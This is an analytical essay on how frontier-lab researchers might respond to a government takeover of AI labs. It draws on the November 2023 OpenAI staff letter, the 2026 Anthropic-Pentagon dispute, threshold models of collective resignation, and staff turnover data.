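How many labs the government takes may matter more than how it treats the staff. Consider a researcher who earns $2 million a year and would give up another $1 million a year to keep working at the frontier. The job is then worth $3 million a year to them in all. The government takes over the lab, cuts the salary to $1.5 million and imposes secrecy rules that the researcher would pay $500,000 a year to avoid. A move would cost $400,000, partly in lost shares and partly because good teams are hard to rebuild. (Meta hired stars from rival labs for tens of millions of dollars each, and in early 2026 jhallard still did not count it among the leaders.)

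All the figures here are invented, in millions of dollars a year:

| | Stay | Leave when one lab is taken | Leave when all labs are taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Value of frontier work | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Secrecy and lost freedom | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of moving | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.8 |

The researcher moves to a rival if the government takes over only this lab, but stays if it takes over all the frontier labs, because the best alternative is then an ordinary technology job. The state-run lab is equally unpleasant in both cases. The takeover would have to make the job worse by more than $400,000 a year for this person to leave when there are rivals to join, and by more than $2.2 million a year when there are none.

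"All labs" has to mean every lab the researcher would be willing to join. A well-funded allied project abroad would put researchers in roughly the middle column, at least if they were willing to emigrate. A rival that had already lost its chip supply would belong in the last column even if it were still private.

The same reasoning leads to different choices for other people. Someone with a deep objection to military work might count the takeover as a loss of $2.5 million a year, and would leave whether the government took one lab or all of them. The very rich can also retire. A wealthy colleague with otherwise identical preferences might value a year of complete freedom at $2.5 million. Before the takeover, this colleague works because the job is worth more to them. If the government takes one lab, they move to a rival and the country keeps their skills, but if it takes every lab, they retire.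 Taking every lab therefore keeps the researcher from the earlier example in the state project but drives the wealthy colleague out of the field. Which effect is larger depends on how many key researchers are that rich, and jhallard's "surprising fraction" is not enough to determine it.

Closing off rival labs also weakens researchers' bargaining position. Schneier and Sanders advise dissatisfied staff to look elsewhere, provided the remaining private labs can still afford much higher pay. If no such labs remained, the government could cut pay or tighten the rules much further before researchers began to resign.

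The state could not expect the same work from researchers who stayed. For the researcher in the last column, the job has fallen in value from $3 million to $2 million, but the alternative is worth $800,000, so the researcher stays. Some people in that position would still work hard because the problems interest them, while others would do only what their contract required. If a hundred researchers stayed but did three-quarters of what they used to, the project would get less done than if fifteen average ones quit and the other eighty-five worked as before.

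## What OpenAI's staff letter of November 2023 shows

No government has taken over a frontier lab, so the closest test of these arguments is a dispute inside a private one. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, and almost all of the company's employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors brought him back. The directors agreed to bring him back the next day. The episode shows how quickly a lab's staff can organize, but it is much weaker evidence that they would have left, because the signers never had to make that choice.

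### Five days in November

A nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI, under a structure that kept investors from running the company. On 16 November, four directors signed a document dismissing Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They announced the decision the next day, a Friday, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, from the board. GeekWire reports that Brockman quit within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers.

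Over the weekend, investors and executives tried to reverse the decision. The directors had made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, but Murati soon sided with Altman. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, or the executive team would quit. The directors did not resign, and Murati was still at OpenAI on Monday.

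On Sunday night, the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Dozens of employees announced they were quitting. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that his company, OpenAI's largest investor, would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. The staff letter came out on Monday morning, 20 November. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced Altman's return.

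### What the signers threatened

The signers demanded that the board reinstate Altman and Brockman, and that every director resign after the board had appointed two new independent directors. Otherwise, they wrote, they "may choose to resign" and join a new Microsoft subsidiary under the two men. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reports that, according to the signers, Microsoft had promised every OpenAI employee a position there. They then wrote more firmly that "We will take this step imminently" unless the board met the demands.

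The staff wrote that they "may" resign and would do so "imminently", which left each signer free to stay and set no date. Signing did not require anyone to resign. The staff also settled for less than they had asked for. They had written that they could not work for the existing directors, but they went back to work under one of them, D'Angelo, who kept a seat on the new board. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back.

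Counts of the signatures differ, mainly because people kept signing all day. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) gives about 500 at first. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* reports more than 650 before noon, and *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reports 738 by 5:10 p.m. Eastern time. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gives 747 by the end of Monday. Other accounts give 745, and one from 2026 gives more than 750. OpenAI had about 770 employees, so roughly 97 percent signed and about 25 did not.

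### How executives organized the letter

Much of what the public knows about the letter's origins came out in the 2026 trial of *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had sued the company, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The jury decided in May that Musk had sued too late, so it never ruled on what happened in November 2023. But the testimony and exhibits show that some of OpenAI's leaders helped the staff revolt.

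Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that Murati's name was first on the letter. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. In one, Altman asked whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. Murati replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". Early on Monday, she told Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that the board seemed close to resigning, explaining that Sutskever had "signed our petition".

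The letter also suggests that its writers were close to management. The passages from it in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* focus on the leadership team's failed talks with the directors, which ordinary employees would not have attended.

The employees' most senior manager signed the letter first, and the chief executive they wanted back was discussing when to send it, so the employees did not have to find one another and draft a common demand. The published messages don't show who wrote the letter or whether managers asked people to sign. They are also selective, as GeekWire points out, because Musk's lawyers chose exhibits that supported their case.

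### Why almost everyone signed

Several motives pushed employees the same way, and a count of signatures can't separate them.

Loyalty to Altman and Brockman was one motive. In an email that weekend, Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted the two men to say they would resign. Pachocki and others quit on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. Their resignations are the best evidence that some people would have left without a guaranteed job, although researchers that senior could expect an offer from almost any lab.

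But people who distrusted Altman signed too. Sutskever had given the other directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a pattern of lying, and most of its screenshots came from Murati. According to Fortune (2026), Sutskever testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed the threat to join Microsoft because she feared the staff would otherwise end up there, and that she expected Microsoft to care even less about safety.

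Microsoft's offer made the threat believable. By Saturday evening, its lawyers had the papers for a new subsidiary ready to file. The American Bazaar reports that Nadella later testified the legal work took less than 24 hours. He also testified that hiring the OpenAI team could have cost about $25 billion, including the value of the shares they would give up. Split evenly among 770 people, that is about $32 million each, though senior staff would surely have received far more than the rest.

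Employees had no such figure in writing. Best of AI, summarizing a Business Insider report, says Microsoft promised only verbally to match their pay, and some doubted it would. Other companies were also recruiting. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) describes the software company Salesforce competing with Microsoft for defectors. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, offered to match researchers' salaries. Murati asked Nadella for a public show of support so that "we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Musk.

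Many employees don't seem to have wanted the Microsoft jobs. They thought Microsoft was slow and bureaucratic, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023). Wccftech, relaying the same interviews, reports that a former employee called the move a bluff. These accounts come from a few unnamed people who spoke after their side had won, when calling the threat a bluff could no longer weaken it. Still, the accounts fit what Campbell said under oath.

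A pending share sale gave employees a financial reason to want Altman back. Investors led by Thrive Capital had offered to buy employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion. The offer was due to close in early December, and the investors had not yet paid. Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. A typical employee had shares worth about $2 million, earned over four years, and SemiAnalysis estimated that key employees held more than $10 million.

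Even someone who was indifferent to Altman could have signed to save the sale. But, as Fortune noted, anyone who then went to Microsoft would lose the sale. The money therefore encouraged people to threaten to leave but discouraged them from leaving. Money did not motivate everyone. Sutskever testified that he had not worried about losing his shares.

Pressure from colleagues is the hardest motive to measure. Toner said in May 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Toner lost her board seat because of the revolt, so she has an interest in this explanation, but other accounts partly support it. Wccftech reports that some employees felt pressure to sign, and The Irish Times reports that staff pressed Sutskever to change sides over the weekend. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley gave secondhand testimony that the directors had heard reports of Altman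 and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup".

OpenAI's exit agreements also let the company cancel a former employee's vested (already earned) shares if the person criticized it. Fortune (2024) reports that Altman later confirmed the clause existed and said the company had never used it.

There is faint evidence that alignment researchers were slower to sign than other staff. A paper on interpreting what goes on inside a model had nine authors still at OpenAI, and an informal count found that only five of them had signed when about 90 percent of all staff had. Nine people are too few to prove much, and some may have signed later. jhallard expects alignment researchers to be the first to leave a state-run lab, but in this dispute they may have been among the more reluctant to sign.

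### How one resignation can become a hundred

A group can become almost unanimous even if few of its members would have acted alone. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how in 1978 with a model in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does.

Suppose each of a lab's 100 researchers has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must quit before they will. One researcher has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first quits without waiting for anyone, which leads the second to quit. Those two departures lead the third to quit, and this continues until everyone has left.

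Now suppose only the researcher with threshold 1 changes, becoming a little more cautious and waiting for two departures before quitting. The researcher with threshold 0 still quits, but nobody has a threshold of 1 any more. The two people with threshold 2 never see a second departure, and 99 of the 100 stay.

The two labs are almost identical, with average thresholds of 49.5 and 49.51, so no staff survey could tell them apart. This is a reason to distrust confident forecasts in either direction, even from insiders. Sutskever had worked with OpenAI's staff for years and helped set off the crisis, yet he testified that he had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

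A guaranteed job lowers thresholds because it makes leaving early less risky. Suppose it lowers everyone's by one, except for the person already at 0. In the lab where only one person quit, two people now have a threshold of 1. They follow the first, which makes three departures, and then everyone else leaves. Removing outside options raises thresholds. If everyone's threshold rises by one in the lab that emptied, nobody has a threshold of 0, so nobody leaves.

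A public letter lets people commit themselves before anyone has left. An OpenAI employee who would quit only after 400 colleagues had would normally have to wait for those 400 to leave. On Monday morning, that employee could instead see about 500 names on the letter. Signing is also a much smaller step than quitting, so people will sign before they are ready to resign. Once nearly everyone has signed, the missing names stand out, and some of the last signers may have signed only to avoid being conspicuous.

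If the directors had refused, the employees would have had to decide whether to actually resign, a harder decision than signing the letter. Some would have gone to Microsoft on the first day. Many more might have followed them, or the departures might have stopped at a few dozen; the 747 signatures are compatible with either outcome.

The model leaves out that some people's signatures matter more than others'. Murati treated Sutskever's signature as a sign that the board was about to fall, and she would not have read one more engineer's name that way. The rapid growth of the list also does not prove a chain reaction, since some people probably signed late because they woke up late or heard about the letter late.

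### The same revolt against a government

OpenAI's employees had an exceptionally good outside option. Microsoft already supplied the company's computing power and had a license to its technology, so people who moved there could have continued much of their work. If a government took over one lab, a rival might offer its researchers jobs and chips, but probably not the models they had been building. A rival that sold to the same government might also hesitate to hire hundreds of them at once. Microsoft had a strong commercial reason to act, since Nadella's worst outcome was that "all these people leave and they go to our competition". If the government took over every frontier lab, no American company could make researchers an offer like Microsoft's.

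The employees also had a leader who wanted to return and could take them with him if he could not. A government could avoid this by leaving the chief executive in place. Loyalty would then be a reason to stay, at least if the chief executive accepted the takeover. A board with enough government directors could dismiss a popular chief executive, but that would be the riskiest course because it would give the staff someone to rally around, much as OpenAI's directors did.

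Employees' shares would probably influence them differently in a nationalization. In 2023, a single decision by four directors could save a share sale that was weeks from completion. After a nationalization, the value of the shares would depend on the compensation the government paid, which staff might increase by threatening to resign but not by resigning. They could well sign a similar letter to get better terms, with even less intention of leaving.

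A gradual takeover would lack a single event like Altman's removal, which gave everyone at OpenAI the same grievance on the same afternoon. Employees would have months to organize, but the government could use that time to offer bonuses and speak to key researchers one at a time. A sudden order would be more like November 2023, especially if it removed managers or forced a change to a model overnight.

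The largest difference from a state takeover is who would have to give way. OpenAI's directors had no way to keep the staff and no money of their own. Investors were considering legal action against them, and one of the four had changed sides. Even so, on Monday they were prepared to test whether employees would really quit, a person with knowledge of the talks told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times. The directors gave way about a day later.

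A president would be under less immediate pressure than OpenAI's board was. Courts might take months to decide a challenge, officials could restrict rivals' access to chips, and backing down to a company's employees on a question of national security would be embarrassing. But a government's position would be weaker in one respect, because it would have taken over the lab in order to use its models. Toner told OpenAI's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission, which was at least a coherent position for a board whose task was to protect the public from dangerous AI. A government could hardly make that argument about a lab it had taken over to use, and the lab's researchers would know that.

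### Where the signers went

Some of the best-known signers still left OpenAI within about a year, while Altman was in charge. Sutskever never regained his board seat and mostly stayed out of public view, according to Fortune (2024). He resigned in May 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence, and later testified that he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. Fortune (2024) reports that investors soon gave the start-up $1 billion, or $100 million per employee.

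Murati left in September 2024. Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, announced their departures the same day. Fortune (2024) reports that Altman told staff the three had decided to leave "independently of each other and amicably". John Schulman, a co-founder, had moved to Anthropic the month before. McGrew, Zoph and Schulman very probably signed the letter, since almost everyone did.

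Campbell left at the end of 2024. OpenAI was dissolving her team, which studied the risks of AGI, and she saw no other job there that would let her do the work she cared about. About half the team left too. Campbell, Sutskever and Murati all certainly signed the letter and later left. McGrew, Zoph and Schulman also left, and may have signed.

Days after the crisis, Fortune (2023) warned that some of OpenAI's best people might leave to start a rival, as Anthropic's founders had done in 2020. Sutskever did so six months later. The departures came one at a time, for different reasons and without an ultimatum, so a government that relied on open letters for warning would have missed them. It would hardly have noticed them in the headcount either, which grew from about 750 to at least 3,500 in the ten months after the letter.

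OpenAI remained a leading lab even though it had by then lost its chief scientist, chief technology officer and chief research officer. But it had kept its compute and could still hire, whereas a lab under state control might not find replacements as easily.

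## How AI staff have responded to pressure from governments

Unlike the OpenAI revolt of 2023, some disputes have involved a government. In these, AI staff objected to military work or to the way officials treated a lab. Thousands of people signed letters, but only a handful publicly resigned. None of these disputes involved a government takeover. The closest was the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, when officials threatened to force the company to supply its model on terms it had refused.

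### Google and Project Maven in 2018

Google quietly joined Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. When employees found out in 2018, thousands protested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). They did not want Google in the business of war and feared that its AI could lead to deaths on the battlefield. Press accounts at the time reported about 4,000 petition signatures, from a workforce of roughly 85,000, and about a dozen resignations.

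Those dozen people left before Google gave way. The company then let the contract lapse and pledged not to use AI in weapons (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*). The staff had won inside Google, but Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*), so the protest only delayed the Pentagon.

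The victory at Google did not last either. *In its fight with the Pentagon* (Kahn, 2026) describes the company quietly rebuilding its ties with the military over the following years. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced that it would use Google's Gemini models.

### The ultimatum to Anthropic

Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon barred the military from using the company's model, Claude, for mass surveillance or in weapons that attack without a human decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to replace those limits with permission for "any lawful purpose". Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Tuesday, 24 February 2026, and the company had until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to agree.

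Officials threatened to cancel the contract and label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Kahn explains that the label would stop companies that do business with the Pentagon from using Anthropic's models. Hegseth also threatened to use the DPA to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that officials would be treating Claude as a danger to national security if they applied the label and as essential if they used the DPA.

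On Thursday, Amodei wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede". He may have refused partly because of his staff. O'Brien and Toropin thought Amodei could lose the trust of top researchers if he gave in, because they had joined over Anthropic's promise to build AI responsibly. Kahn reports speculation that at least some employees would resign if the company gave in. This speculation came from outside commentators, and because Amodei refused, it was never tested. Giving in would have been the best test so far of whether researchers leave a lab that submits to the state.

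President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon chose to label the company a supply-chain risk rather than invoke the Defense Production Act, and formally applied the label in March. According to Nolan, the government had previously used that label only for foreign companies.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

People who worked for Anthropic's competitors quickly supported it. In an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", employees of Google and OpenAI asked their own leaders to keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in".

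The letter gained signatures for days. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 on 27 February. A day later, the letter's site showed signatures from 573 current Google employees and 93 current OpenAI employees, according to Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), a blog post that reproduced the site. Later totals range from nearly 900 in Nolan's article to almost 1,000 in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

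Signing carried little risk. The organizers let people withhold their names from the public, and Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that only about half of the first 450 signers gave theirs. The signers' position also had respected supporters. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had run Project Maven, called Anthropic's limits "reasonable". Sam Altman said on television that Friday that OpenAI shared them, so an OpenAI employee who signed that morning was publicly agreeing with the chief executive.

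More than 100 of Google's AI staff asked its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to apply Anthropic's limits to Gemini, according to The Decoder, citing the New York Times. A coalition that included the Alphabet Workers Union and Amazon Employees for Climate Justice urged Google, Amazon and Microsoft to refuse the Pentagon. Its members also asked the companies to disclose their contracts with immigration agencies. That dispute predates Anthropic's and mainly concerns the employers.

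The clearest protest against the government itself was a court brief supporting Anthropic, which filed two lawsuits over the label on 9 March. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed the brief within hours. They signed in a personal capacity and argued that punishing Anthropic would harm American competitiveness in AI. Self-interest doesn't explain the brief well, because their employers stood to gain Anthropic's lost contracts. Later that month, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked most of the government's measures and noted that many outside briefs had described harm to the public, including a chill on open discussion of AI safety.

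The brief's signers had no reason to resign, because their employers had not imposed the label. People who object to what their government does can write to a judge, vote or talk to the press without leaving their jobs. Resignation makes more sense as a protest against an employer. OpenAI gave its staff something to protest about on the same Friday that Altman appeared on television.

### Who left OpenAI over its own deal

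OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after its all-staff meeting and Trump's order against Anthropic, according to Goldman's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (2026). The company said it had secured the same limits as Anthropic by other means. But it had accepted "all lawful use" wording that leaves room for interpretation, as The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026) notes.

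Caitlin Kalinowski is the one person on record as resigning over OpenAI's Pentagon deal. She worked on robotics and hardware, had joined from Meta in November 2024, and announced in early March that she had left on "principle". She wrote that spying on Americans without a court's approval and letting weapons kill without a person's permission both "deserved more deliberation than they got". Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) describes her complaint as mainly about process. She also wrote that AI has an important role in national security, so she was not objecting to military work in general, and better rules and a slower decision might have kept her.

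Kalinowski was senior, but probably not the kind of key researcher who matters for a takeover. OpenAI responded to the coverage by saying she was responsible for hardware and operations within robotics, was "not a researcher", and did not lead the robotics engineers. The company had an interest in playing down her departure, but its description of her job is specific and easy to check.

A more important researcher, vice president of research Max Schwarzer, left for Anthropic in the same week. In the announcement quoted by exchange4media's *OpenAI’s VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026), Schwarzer cited a return to hands-on work in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and respect for colleagues who had already made the move. The quoted passage doesn't mention the Pentagon. It mentions supporting friends at Anthropic "at this important time", which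 could refer to the dispute or to something else, so it's unclear whether Schwarzer resigned in protest.

### Google signs a classified contract

In April 2026, Google was negotiating to let the Pentagon use Gemini in classified work. On April 27, more than 600 employees sent an open letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that they included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents.

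Google had signed by the next day. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at DeepMind, wrote of feeling "incredibly ashamed" to hold that job and wondered how to work that day. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had signed the letter, said management mostly answered staff concerns by encouraging people to trust the company's leaders to sign good contracts, The Next Web reports, citing Bloomberg.

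Staff then tried to gain bargaining power without leaving. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepMind workers turned to the Communication Workers Union and held a vote as part of a campaign to stop the US Defense Department and the Israeli military from using Google's AI. People who expect to resign soon have little reason to organize a union. Nobody has published a reliable count of resignations over the contract.

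By then, refusing had become much harder for Google than in 2018. Fortune lists OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon as having agreed to similar contracts. Google could expect the Pentagon to buy from them instead, and it had just seen the government blacklist Anthropic. Its competitors' contracts also limited where its staff could go. Anthropic was the one obvious American lab for a DeepMind researcher who wanted to do frontier work without a comparable military contract.

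### Where the Anthropic dispute stands

Hegseth had applied the supply-chain label under two different laws, so the case went to two courts, which disagreed. In August, Lin struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

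On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation a reasonable response to Anthropic's refusal and accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products.

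Anthropic's researchers have not had to choose between their principles and their jobs, because their chief executive refused for them and could bear the consequences. If the label survives, the next chief executive to face such pressure, at any lab, will have more to lose by refusing, and more of the choice will be left to individual employees.

### Researchers as a veto on company deals

By autumn, some researchers were influencing their labs' dealings with Washington without quitting. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an Axios article of 2 October, describes a small group of elite researchers who challenge executives and complicate negotiations with the government. According to Curi, any deal a lab makes with the Trump administration also has to satisfy the lab's top scientists. Researchers complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a new agreement with the Pentagon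 after the February clash. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized.

AI researchers have power because they are scarce. The best-paid have received packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation to keep top talent. A source close to the administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, but a White House official called the company an incredible partner. Much of this evidence comes from unnamed people with interests of their own. People close to the companies said that executives were also responding to public anger and safety incidents, so Brockman might have dropped the donation even without pressure from staff.

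Researchers have resisted some government pressure, but some have also supported regulation. Employees told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI to work with state lawmakers on regulation, and the company backed a California auditing bill at the last minute. More than 1,000 people at the leading labs signed "pacing the frontier", a July letter about slowing AI development that called for tools built with international coordination. The letter appeared while the administration was restricting the release of new models with few clear rules (Fortune, 2026). Officials had recently made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. Some people who would resist a Pentagon order might therefore accept, or even want, a government that could slow the labs down.

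Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was another protest against an employer. Coxon, a researcher, left by early September and publicly attacked the company's safety practices. Several colleagues endorsed his concerns but kept their jobs. Anthropic had won admiration only months earlier for defying the Pentagon, but Coxon still left over a different issue.

On 1 October, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken the "deep level of trust" that keeps its systems safe. Curi treats the firings as a sign of how much dissent the company will tolerate, but the public account doesn't show whether the three had been critics or what information was involved. A state-run lab with classified work would have stricter secrecy rules and could lose outspoken staff through similar firings, even if they wanted to stay.

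### The gap between signing and quitting

The workforce figures below are rounded totals for Google's parent company, Alphabet, and for OpenAI. The counts for "We Will Not Be Divided" are those shown on the letter's site on 28 February.

| Protest | Workforce | Signed | Share | Resignations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | 85,000 | about 4,000 | 4.7% | about 12 | Google let the contract end |
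| "We Will Not Be Divided", Google | 190,000 | 573 | 0.3% | no reliable count | Google signed a classified contract in April |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", OpenAI | 4,500 | 93 | 2.1% | 1 publicly over the deal | OpenAI signed, with stated limits |
| Letter to Pichai, 2026 | 190,000 | more than 600 | 0.3% | no reliable count | Google signed |

At Google in 2018, there was about one resignation for every 330 signatures. OpenAI had 93 signatures and one resignation, Kalinowski's, though it isn't known whether Kalinowski also signed. Because the OpenAI ratio is based on a single resignation, one more or one fewer would change it greatly.

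The shares understate how common opposition was among the people who build the models. Most of Alphabet's employees sell advertising, run data centers or work on products far from Gemini, and no public count separates DeepMind's researchers from everyone else. If 300 of the 573 Google signers came from a research group of 3,000, a tenth of that group would have signed, not 0.3 percent. (Both numbers are invented.)

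OpenAI allows a better comparison, because about 97 percent of its staff signed the letter of November 2023 and only 2 percent signed the 2026 letter. The company was about six times larger by then, but that cannot explain the fall. The 2023 letter had the backing of senior managers, protected a share sale and came with a job offer from Microsoft. The 2026 signers had none of these advantages, and within a day their chief executive had made the deal they were worried about. A government taking over a lab would face resistance on something like the 2023 scale if management led it, but closer to the 2026 scale if management cooperated.

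The 2026 signers asked their leaders to refuse certain uses of AI but didn't threaten to leave, so they also broke no promise by staying. Their letter shouldn't be read as a failed ultimatum, still less as a list of people ready to quit.

Public resignations are a poor measure of how many employees quit over government pressure. Suppose a tenth of OpenAI's 4,500 employees leave in an ordinary year, or about 37 a month. If five of the people who left in March had quit over the Pentagon deal, nobody outside the company would have noticed unless they posted about it. People who are negotiating with a new employer or hold shares in their old one have good reason to keep quiet.

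AI staff were never united against defense work. In a small study published in 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed AI professionals at US companies about Pentagon-funded projects. Most were positive or neutral, and they were more willing to work on projects with a humanitarian purpose. But the survey took place before the 2026 dispute and before most of today's frontier researchers were hired, and people willing to take on a Pentagon-funded project may not be willing to work for the state full-time.

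### Would they stay whatever happened?

These episodes may show that AI staff complain and then stay whatever their employer does, or that employers conceded enough that hardly anyone had to leave. The second explanation fits Anthropic and Project Maven well, since Amodei refused the Pentagon outright and Google dropped Maven after the first resignations. It partly fits OpenAI, which signed but told its staff that the contract ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Employees who wanted to stay could believe that or, if they didn't, wait to see how the Pentagon used the models.

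Google's April 2026 contract fits the first reading. Staff asked the company to refuse the contract, but it signed, offering them little beyond a request to trust the leadership. No visible wave of resignations followed. If concessions kept people at Google, more should have left this time than in 2018, when about a dozen left even though the company was about to back down.

But staff have to accept much less under a contract than they would under a takeover. Most Google researchers could keep doing the same work for the same employer and never see a classified system. An engineer whom the government ordered to remove a model's refusals would be directly involved. The Google episode is evidence that researchers will stay when they object to something their employer does but aren't involved in it, as most people do when they dislike something their employer sells. It is much weaker evidence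 about researchers who would have to do the objectionable work themselves.

Staff pressure may not have caused the employers' concessions, so they are also weaker evidence than they appear. Amodei had his own convictions and a reputation to protect, and the contract was small for a company then valued at $380 billion. OpenAI had commercial reasons to promise the public limits, whatever its researchers wanted. Showing that the fear of resignations influenced these companies would require records of executives weighing that fear, and Curi's unnamed sources are the closest evidence so far.

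Overall, the evidence suggests that most staff will tolerate a good deal they dislike, and that executives who depend on a few researchers avoid testing how much those few will tolerate. A takeover would make this harder to avoid, because executives could no longer refuse the government on their researchers' behalf.

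## How often researchers change labs and what holds them

Researchers often leave frontier labs for more money, to pursue a new idea or to follow a friend. The public data are rough, but they suggest that labs lose about a tenth to a fifth of their staff in an ordinary year.

### The ordinary rate of departure

The best-known retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public LinkedIn profiles. At Anthropic, 80 percent of new hires were still there after two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. The hires joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The figures cover all kinds of staff, from recruiters to research scientists, and Meta's cover the whole company.

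These figures cover two years, so the yearly losses are smaller. If the risk of leaving is the same in both years, a lab that keeps 80 percent of its hires for two years keeps about 89 percent each year (0.89 × 0.89 is about 0.8). On that assumption, about 11 percent of staff leave Anthropic each year, 12 percent leave DeepMind, 18 percent leave OpenAI and 20 percent leave Meta.

In August 2026, the British company Zeki Data used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, excluding managers and executives. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 such people for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to roughly 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

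The ratio depends on hiring as well as departures. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 researchers and lose 100 in a year. If one hires 2,200 people and the other hires 200, their ratios are 22 and 2, although both have an attrition rate of 10 percent.

Zeki's growth rates allow rough estimates of hires and departures separately. Anthropic's technical staff has grown by about 152 percent a year. A lab that starts the year with 100 people and adds 152, with 22 hires per departure, must have hired about 159 people and lost about 7. The same calculation for OpenAI, which has grown by 97 percent a year, gives about 21 departures per 100 people. Neither result is precise, because the growth rates seem to be averages since 2022 while the ratios are for 2025, but they are reasonably close to the 11 and 18 percent from LinkedIn.

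These rates help to judge the stage of jhallard's scenario in which three or four important people leave within a month. jhallard also imagines a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers. If a tenth of them leave in a normal year, the lab loses between one and two a month on average, and by chance alone would lose three or more in about one month out of four. If a fifth leave each year, it would lose three or more in most months. An outsider could therefore easily mistake that stage for an ordinary month. Several such months in a row, or three departures from the same team, would be stronger evidence that something unusual was happening.

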